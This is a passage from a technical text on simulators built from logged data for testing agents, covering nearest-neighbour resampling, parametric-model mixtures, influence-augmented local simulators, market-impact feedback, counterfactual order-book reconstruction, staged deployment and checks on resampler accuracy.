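Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, used this kind of simulator to study how Amazon could keep deliveries within its warehouses' capacity. They replayed demand, prices, costs and delivery times, and simulated the stock of up to 500,000 products, each with its own ordering policy. A planner announces a cost for using delivery capacity, and the policies order less when the cost is higher. The researchers trained a model on simulated runs to predict total deliveries under any sequence of costs. Its average error against real deliveries was 15.2% without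 a capacity limit and 11.1% when the target for deliveries was 20% lower.

These errors are weaker evidence about the planner's influence than they seem. Suppose the lower target cut real deliveries from 100 to 80. Errors of this size could mean predictions of 115 and 71, a fall of 44, or 85 and 89, a slight rise. If both errors went in the same direction, the predicted change would be much closer to the real fall of 20. Replaying delivery times is also riskier here than for a single product, because thousands of policies respond to the same cost at once.

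If no known rule gives the response to the agent's actions, a tester can fit the response by regression and resample only the residuals, as in the modified streamflow method. In the trading example, the simulator adds the fitted effect of the agent's orders to a resampled residual. If the regression includes both the current and previous orders, this gives the correct −14.5 even if nobody in the log sold more than 0.4 units, because the true response is linear. If the true response to an order of $u$ units were $\sqrt{u}$, a line through the origin fitted at 0.4 would overstate the effect of a one-unit order by 58%. The regression doesn't remove confounding, so in the confounded log it gives the same wrong answer as matching on both orders.

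### Nearest neighbours with a parametric model for the gaps

A fitted model can also take over only where the log is thin. Gottesman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a simulator that chooses at every step between copying the nearest recorded transition and using a parametric model fitted to the log. It estimates the error of each and picks the smaller:

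$$\text{copying: } \hat{L}\,d, \qquad\quad \text{parametric model: } \max_i \lVert \hat{f}(x_i,a) - x_i' \rVert.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest recorded state with the same action $a$, and $\hat{f}$ is the parametric model's prediction. The maximum runs over nearby transitions with action $a$, from state $x_i$ to $x_i'$. The simulator estimates the local Lipschitz constant $\hat{L}$ from pairs of nearby transitions. For each pair, it divides the distance between their next states by the distance between their starting states, and it keeps the largest ratio.

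In the room example, a parametric model in which heating always adds 1 degree is wrong by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on the three heater-on entries, so its estimated error is 0.2. No two of these entries differ more in their next temperatures than in their starting ones, which gives $\hat{L} = 1$. At 19.4 degrees, the nearest entry is 0.4 away, so the simulator uses the model and moves to 20.4. At 19.1, the nearest entry is 0.1 away, so the simulator copies that entry's next temperature, 20.1.

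"Nearby" means within a radius equal to the parametric model's average error divided by the Lipschitz constant for the whole log. If that radius contains no transitions, the simulator uses the parametric model, on the assumption that it extrapolates better. In one demonstration, an agent crosses a map where wind pushes it off course, and the parametric model includes the size of each step but not the wind. The true journey takes 40 steps. The parametric model alone predicts 18, and copying alone never reaches the goal because part of the route is missing from the log. The mixture predicts 31, which is still too low because it uses the parametric model to cross the gap and so leaves out the wind there.

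Choosing the better model at each step can also lead a path into a region where both models are poor. A second version therefore plans ahead, searching for the sequence of choices with the smallest bound on the error in total reward. In a toy problem built to show this, the error was 32.5 for the parametric model, 39 for copying, 39.5 for the step-by-step mixture and 17 for the planned one (which knew the true reward errors). On two simulated groups of patients, the differences were much smaller:

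| Relative error | Parametric | Copying | Mixture | Planned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| HIV | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The mixture clearly improves on copying, but in these tests it was little better than the parametric model alone. In another test, with a simulated two-link arm, copying alone beat the mixture once the log covered nearly all the heights the arm could reach. Gottesman and colleagues think the mixture used the wrong model because its error estimates were inaccurate.

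The error estimates also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a market, two nearly identical order books can precede quite different price changes. This would make the ratio $\hat{L}$ huge, so the simulator would favour the parametric model even where the log is dense. To use the method on order books, a tester would need to compare distributions of outcomes instead, which Gottesman and colleagues leave to future work. The mixture addresses only coverage, since both of its models use the same recorded state and learn from the same logged actions.

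### Adding a response

If the simulated state doesn't carry a delayed effect forward, a tester can add the effect explicitly. Noble and colleagues did this for their order-book model, in which the price stayed at its peak after a large order. They keep a running total of recent trades,

$$\phi_t = \sum_{t_k < t} \Big(1 + \frac{t - t_k}{50}\Big)^{-3/2} \varepsilon_k \sqrt{V_k},$$

where $t_k$ is the time of a trade in seconds, $V_k$ its size, and $\varepsilon_k$ is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. After net buying, the simulator multiplies the probability of a sale by $e^{m\phi_t}$. After net selling, it raises the probability of a purchase in the same way. With this feedback, the simulated impact grew less than proportionally during a large order, and the price recovered part of the way afterwards.

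The size of the recovery depends on $m$, which Noble and colleagues set to 0.036 so that simulated ten-minute orders would follow a theoretical curve. On that curve, 41% of the peak impact remains one execution length after the order ends, and 15% remains after ten. On the curve that Bucci and colleagues fitted to US shares, the figures are 72% and 47%. Using the theoretical target for those shares would therefore probably make buying back after a sale look too expensive. Noble and colleagues call their target illustrative and recommend using a firm's own execution data where available. They also fitted the feedback to ordinary trades by maximum likelihood and found that it faded more slowly over the first few minutes. In both cases, the researchers built the recovery into the simulation, so its presence is not evidence about the market.

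A nearest-neighbour simulator could apply the same idea by changing the odds of drawing each of the $K$ matches. Suppose that after a run of sales, four of 20 matches show a one-tick fall, one shows a one-tick rise, and the rest show no change. If the simulator draws the rising match four times as often as each of the others, the expected change goes from −0.15 ticks to zero. A larger weight would make the price recover on average. This would compensate for a missing history, but the tester has to know the right weight.

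Suau, He and colleagues (2022) also trained a neural network to supply the missing response. In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, they simulate only the agent's surroundings in detail and use the network to predict what comes in from everywhere else. They use "influence" to mean the effect of the wider system on these surroundings, including any reaction to the agent's earlier actions. In their traffic problem, the agent controls the lights at one of 25 intersections, and the network predicts whether a car will enter from each of four lanes. In their warehouse problem, the agent is one of 36 robots, and the network predicts where its four neighbours are, because they may take items the agent was going to fetch.

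In both problems, agents trained this way did as well as agents trained in a simulator of the whole system, in about a third of the time. With an untrained network, whose predictions were very inaccurate, the traffic agents did much worse, but the warehouse agents did reasonably well. Warehouse items disappeared at unrealistic rates, but a robot could still learn how to collect them.

An inaccurate response can therefore be good enough for training, but estimating how well an agent will do requires more accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022), the researchers proved a bound on the resulting error. If the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\xi$ on average, then over $H$ steps with rewards of at most $R$ in size, an agent's estimated value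 is off by at most

$$R\,\xi\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With 20 steps, $R = 1$ and $\xi = 0.01$, this is 2.1. If the best action always beats the alternatives by more than twice the error, both simulators have the same optimal policy. A simulator can therefore identify a clearly best action even when the error makes its estimate of that action's value useless.

Like a resampler, the network needs data with good coverage. It can also learn correlations that hold only under the policy that collected the data, so Suau and colleagues left out the state of the traffic lights and gave it only the positions of the cars. They could collect data from a simulator of the whole system, whereas a tester with only a log can't generate the missing cases.

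### Removing earlier traders' influence

The log may already include the influence of past trading that the simulation is meant to replace. If a bank's records come from days when it was selling, the recorded prices include the impact of those sales. A simulator that adds the impact of a new selling strategy then counts both, although only the new strategy would be trading. Deleting the bank's orders from the log isn't enough, because the log still contains other traders' reactions to them.

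*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the order book might have evolved without the trader. The method assumes that new orders and cancellations arrive at rates that depend on the length of the queue at the best price. The algorithm goes through the record in time order and tracks both the real queue and a hypothetical one without the trader's orders.

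1. If the hypothetical queue would have made an event less likely, the algorithm keeps the recorded event with a probability equal to the ratio of the two rates.
2. If it would have made such events more likely, the algorithm keeps all the recorded ones and adds random extra events to make up the difference.
3. After each event, it updates both queues and recalculates the rates.

In their simulations, cancellations arrive at a rate of $2 + 0.125q$ and new orders at $100 - 0.275q$, where $q$ is the queue length. If the queue holds 240 units, 40 of them the bank's, cancellations arrive at a rate of 32. Without the bank's orders the rate would be 27, so the algorithm keeps each recorded cancellation with a probability of 84%. New orders arrive at a rate of 34 with the bank's orders in the queue and 45 without them, so the algorithm adds extra orders at a rate of 11. With 5 fewer cancellations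 and 11 more new orders per unit of time, the hypothetical queue starts catching up with the real one at 16 units per unit of time.

Some of the steps are random, so each run gives a different possible history, and many runs give a range for the trader's impact. The reconstruction is exact if the assumed rates are right. CausalSim makes a similar correction by removing the old algorithm's effects from its estimates of network conditions.

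Leclère and colleagues applied the method to a day of E-mini S&P 500 futures from May 2025. The data were anonymous, so they invented a strategy by marking ten limit orders as the trader's and treating three as filled and seven as cancelled. They repeated this three times. The estimated impact peaked at about a third of a tick. They had no true value to compare it with, so the exercise shows that the method runs on real data but not that the estimate is accurate. The calculation also assumes that the trader's limit orders don't change the rate at which others send market orders.

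The method could correct a resampler's double counting of large sellers, as in the SOFR example, where half the matching books were recorded during someone else's unfinished order. But the tester would have to know which orders belonged to the large seller, and this is rarely clear from public data. Removing those orders also would not correct for unrecorded news that moved the price at the same time.

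### Randomised actions and staged deployment

Randomising some of the logged actions deals with confounding directly. If the desk in the trading example sometimes replaces its usual order with a random one, those records show the true immediate effect of −1 per unit instead of −1.5. The random orders can also improve coverage if they include sizes that the desk doesn't normally trade. If news affects the price for several steps, a simulator that matches on two successive orders needs both to be random. Randomising each step with a probability of 10% makes both orders random at only 1% of steps, so randomising several steps in a row is more efficient. Random orders can lose money, though, and a clinic can only randomise among treatments that doctors consider acceptable.

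Adaptation requires data from after deployment. A tester can deploy the agent at a small scale, log what happens, rebuild the simulator and then expand. The early data don't always help. Wang and colleagues used early observations from the deployed system to fit a linear correction to three forecasting models, with these average errors against real deliveries:

| Forecasting model | No limit | No limit, corrected | Lower target | Lower target, corrected |
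|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a summary of the product mix | 15.2% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Uses overall totals | 22.8% | 21.0% | 18.1% | 13.8% |
| Predicts each product and adds them up | 16.4% | 20.1% | 13.3% | 16.2% |

The correction made the third model worse. Wang and colleagues think the model's errors have a structure that a straight line can't fix. A tester should therefore check any correction on later data before relying on it.

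How often to rebuild depends on how strongly others respond and whether their behaviour has settled. In the follow-up paper by Suau and colleagues, up to 100 agents learn at once, so each agent's surroundings change as the others improve. The researchers collected new data and retrained the predictors at different intervals over 4 million training steps. With 25 traffic agents, it was important to retrain at least every million steps. With 25 warehouse robots, training once at the start was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. The researchers suggest this may be because frequent updates make agents adapt to behaviour that others soon abandon. A log recorded too soon after a deployment could cause the same problem.

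### Why a small trial can miss large effects

The impact of small trial orders is hard to measure. In the earlier square-root example, an order for 4% of a day's volume moves the price by 10% of the daily volatility, so a trial order one hundredth that size moves it by about 1%. If the tester measures price changes over a whole day, the average impact reaches two standard errors after about 400 full-size orders, or about 40,000 trial orders. A trial of ordinary length would therefore show no impact, even though the full-size order has one.

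Even a precise trial at one size doesn't show how impact grows with size. If the tester assumed that impact was proportional to size, the trial order's 1% of daily volatility would become 100% for the full order, which is ten times too much. In the model by Leclère and colleagues, though, the average impact of limit orders is exactly proportional to the volume posted. To find out how impact changes with size, a tester has to run trials at several sizes, including some close to the intended one.

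The agent's profits can also look fine until its positions grow. Noble and colleagues simulated a strategy that trades on a forecasting signal. When the simulator left out the strategy's impact, profit kept rising as they raised the position limit. When it included the impact, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain limit. Impact costs little at small positions, so it would be hard to tell the two simulators apart from a trial at that size. Other traders may also ignore the agent until it is large enough to be worth responding to, and the early data would not show how large that is.

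A small sample can still work well when the participants hardly affect one another. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, about 20,000 products predicted the combined response of 500,000 almost as accurately as the full set did. But when they shifted the mix heavily towards products with high or low demand, the error of the model that uses only overall totals rose from about 13% to over 20%, so a trial limited to the best-selling products could give a misleading picture of the rest.

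### Checks on a resampler

A tester can run five checks before relying on a nearest-neighbour simulator. The first four need only the log and the agent, while the last needs data from at least two policies.

| Check | Warning sign | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the chosen neighbours | Matches are further away than is usual within the log | Hidden state, confounding, adaptation |
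| Share of steps outside the log's range | The agent often does things with no close precedent | Hidden state, confounding, adaptation |
| Changing $K$ | The estimate moves | Hidden state, confounding, adaptation, and gaps that no logged action fills |
| Adding history to the state | The estimate moves | Hidden state that nobody recorded, confounding by such factors, adaptation |
| Predicting a held-out policy | The prediction misses the recorded result | Adaptation to the new agent, and confounding if the held-out policy used the same hidden information |

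The tester should compare the nearest-neighbour distance just after each of the agent's actions with the nearest-neighbour distances among the logged transitions. Multiplying each distance by a local Lipschitz constant, as Gottesman and colleagues do, gives a rough estimate of the error in the next state. The result still depends on the distance measure. In their HIV simulation, one variable mattered far more for the reward than the others, but Euclidean distance weighted them all equally.

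A range check must apply to the state and action together, before the lookup. Every state after the lookup comes from the log, so a check on those states will always pass. Checking each variable separately is also not enough. The room's log contains temperatures up to 21.2 degrees and both heater settings, but no entry with the heater on above 20.2 degrees. An agent that turns the heater on when the room is at 21 degrees would pass separate checks on temperature and heater setting, even though that combination is outside the logged range.

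The tester can rerun the simulation with different numbers of neighbours $K$, say 5, 20 and 80. If the estimate changes steadily as $K$ grows, the extra neighbours differ systematically from the agent's situation and the log is probably too thin. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. The capped trading log, for example, has plenty of data, but the nearest orders are all sales of about 0.4 units, so the simulator gives −4 at every reasonable $K$ although the truth is −14.5.

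Adding history to the matching variables can change the estimate without improving it. In the trading example, adding the previous order corrected the total in the uncapped log with independent orders but made it worse in the confounded log. An extra variable also makes matches poorer, which alone can change the estimate. As a control, the tester can add the same variable in shuffled order, which worsens the matches just as much but adds no information.

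Whether the predictor needs memory also depends on the agent. Suau and colleagues changed their warehouse so that items always disappeared after exactly eight steps, and trained one predictor with memory and one without. Both predictors worked equally well for robots without memory, but robots with memory did much better when trained in a simulator whose predictor also had memory. A tester who found that history made no difference for a simple agent would have to repeat the check for an agent with memory.

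**Held-out policy.** As in the Puffer tests, the tester builds the simulator without one logged policy's data and then predicts that policy's results. This is the only one of the five checks that compares the simulated response with a real one. It works best if the policies were assigned at random. For example, if all the logged traders acted on the same unrecorded news, the simulator could predict the held-out traders' results perfectly and still be wrong about an agent without the news.

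It helps to compare the whole path as well as the total. In the confounded log, matching on the current order gives nearly the right total, but the simulated price falls by 1.5 at the first sale instead of 1, and it stops falling as soon as the sales end instead of falling by another 0.5. The tester should also run plain replay on the same held-out policy. If replay predicts the results equally well, that policy had too little influence for the test to show whether resampling works for an agent with more.
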